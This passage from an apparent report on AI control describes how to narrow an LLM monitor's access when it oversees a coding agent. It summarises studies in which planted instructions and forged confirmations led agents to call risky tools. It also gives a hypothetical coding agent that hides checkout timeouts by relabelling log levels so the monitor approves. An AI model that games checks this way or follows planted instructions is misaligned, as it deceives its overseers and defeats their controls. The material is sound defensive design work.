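In the second experiment, from *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hid tools from the agent until it needed them. Their software shows a risky tool, such as one that sends email, only when the next step requires it and a trusted source has confirmed a necessary fact, such as the recipient. They compared this method with a filter that also showed only the tools needed for the next step but ignored risk. Each of seven models faced 240 attacks under each method.

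Planted instructions led every model to call a risky tool in 25% of attacks under the simpler filter and in none under the stricter one. All the models still completed the tasks that needed a risky tool. The 25% reflects the test's design, because Iyer and Babu built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. In a separate test, when planted text could forge the confirmation, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time.

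The method classifies all read-only tools as low risk and never requires confirmation for them. If it were applied to a monitor that only reads, it would hide tools the next step did not need, but it would rate reading a log full of passwords as no riskier than reading a list of version numbers. The experiment supports hiding tools in general, but it did not test the risks of reading.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) left every tool available and tested whether information about the tools' privileges would change the agent's choice. Each of 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool worked. The powerful tools always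 worked.

In some runs, each tool had a label giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the agent was told to use the least privilege necessary, and some runs had both the labels and the instruction. The table shows results for the five larger models. "Too early" means the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones, and "safe" means it finished without using any powerful tool.

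| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Safe: no help | Safe: labels | Safe: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

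Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they cut early use by 19.3 percentage points but raised safe completion by only 2.7 points. Adding the instruction helped much more, though the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforced limits but not replace them.

Tool failures caused most of the premature use of powerful tools in two smaller models that were also tested without errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, but used one too early in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. Narrowing a monitor's access means more of its requests are refused, which may push it towards a more powerful tool if one is available. However, the errors in the test were temporary, and a model might react differently to a clear refusal.

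Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The test counts this as an unfinished task, which explains the model's low completion rates. In a monitor, this would be the desired behaviour, equivalent to reporting "could not check".

### The web shop's monitor, rebuilt

The web shop can combine several of these limits. The table assumes that the old monitor had a shell.

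| Part of the monitor | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reads every repository and its history | Fetches the diff for the case, with secrets replaced by labels |
| Machines | Views the whole cluster | Asks the broker how many machines run a given version |
| Errors | Searches all logs | Asks the broker for the number of checkout errors in each hour of a day |
| Tools | A shell | Three fixed requests |
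| Log-in | A permanent account | A credential for each case that expires after 15 minutes |
| Request quota | Shared with the deployment system | Its own quota of 30 requests per case |
| Output to the agent | Verdict and written reasons | Verdict and one of 16 standard messages |
| Output to staff | The same | Verdict and full reasons |

The old monitor opens the deployment log from the earlier example to check whether the release succeeded. The log contains the deployment token, which the monitor can then use through its shell to release software and reach the orders database. A copy of the token also stays in the monitor's transcript.

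The new monitor queries the broker for the number of machines running the new version. The broker returns "100 of 100", and the token stays in the log. Unless the filter misses a credential in the diff, none of the three requests returns a working one, so the procedure for effective authority stops after one round. The new monitor also cannot report that the token is in the log, so the company needs an ordinary scanner to detect it.

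With narrower access, the monitor would also miss some misconduct. Suppose the coding agent cannot fix the timeouts and instead changes a setting in the running cluster so that the checkout service logs each timeout as "information" rather than "error". The change does not appear in the diff. The broker counts only errors, so it reports a drop, and the monitor approves the work. The old monitor could have read the log and noticed the timeouts. The company could add a question about how many customers complete their purchases, but only if somebody thinks of this trick or discovers it later.

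### Must a monitor see what the agent sees?

One objection to all these limits is that a monitor cannot judge an agent without seeing what the agent saw. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what security teams should record for 14 kinds of threat to software built on language models. For prompt injection, the list includes the raw prompt, the documents the model retrieved and the outputs of its tools. A planted instruction may appear in only one of these places, and a monitor that received only counts would miss it.

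The objection is right about some cases. In the experiment by Setia and colleagues, inspecting the environment exposed 33 cases of harm that the transcript did not, and nobody knows how many of them a fixed list of questions would have caught. But it does not follow that every monitor needs full access to every system for every case. The web shop can start with the narrow role and widen it when a particular case requires more:

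1. The monitor returns "could not check" and selects the log or file it needs from a list, with a period of time. It gives its reasons only to staff.
2. The engineer on call approves or refuses the request. This should not be the person who gave the agent its task, who may want the change to pass. If the data concerns customers, the person responsible for that data must also agree.
3. The company's software issues a credential that opens only that resource, through the redaction filter, and expires after 15 minutes.
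4. A new instance of the monitor examines the case. It sends the agent only "approve" or "flag", and its full reasons go to staff.
5. The software records who approved the access and what the monitor read.

The approval has to come through a channel the coding agent cannot write to. Iyer and Babu's test with forged confirmations shows that a support ticket marked "access approved" is not enough. A planted instruction might also lead the monitor to request more access than it needs, so the engineer should see the exact resource and period requested as well as the explanation.

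If one in ten of the 40 daily changes needs wider access and each request takes five minutes, the engineer spends 20 minutes a day on approvals. Each of these changes also waits until the engineer responds.

This procedure helps only when the monitor detects that something is missing. In the example of the relabelled timeouts, the error count looks complete, so nothing triggers a request. To cover such cases, the company can also widen access for a random sample of cases, with an engineer's advance approval. If it examines 5% of changes this way, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n faulty changes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one faulty change, 51% for 14 and 87% for 40. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated misconduct but poor at finding a single serious act, so the company may want to use wider access to examine every change to payments or customer data.

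Staff may also grow tired of approving similar requests. When Ji and colleagues' system blocks an action, it prompts the user to refuse it, allow it once or always allow the same pattern. "Allow once" suits access for a single case. "Always allow" saves time, but each use adds a permanent exception, and enough of them would restore much of the old viewer role. The web shop could make these exceptions expire after a month unless an engineer renews them.
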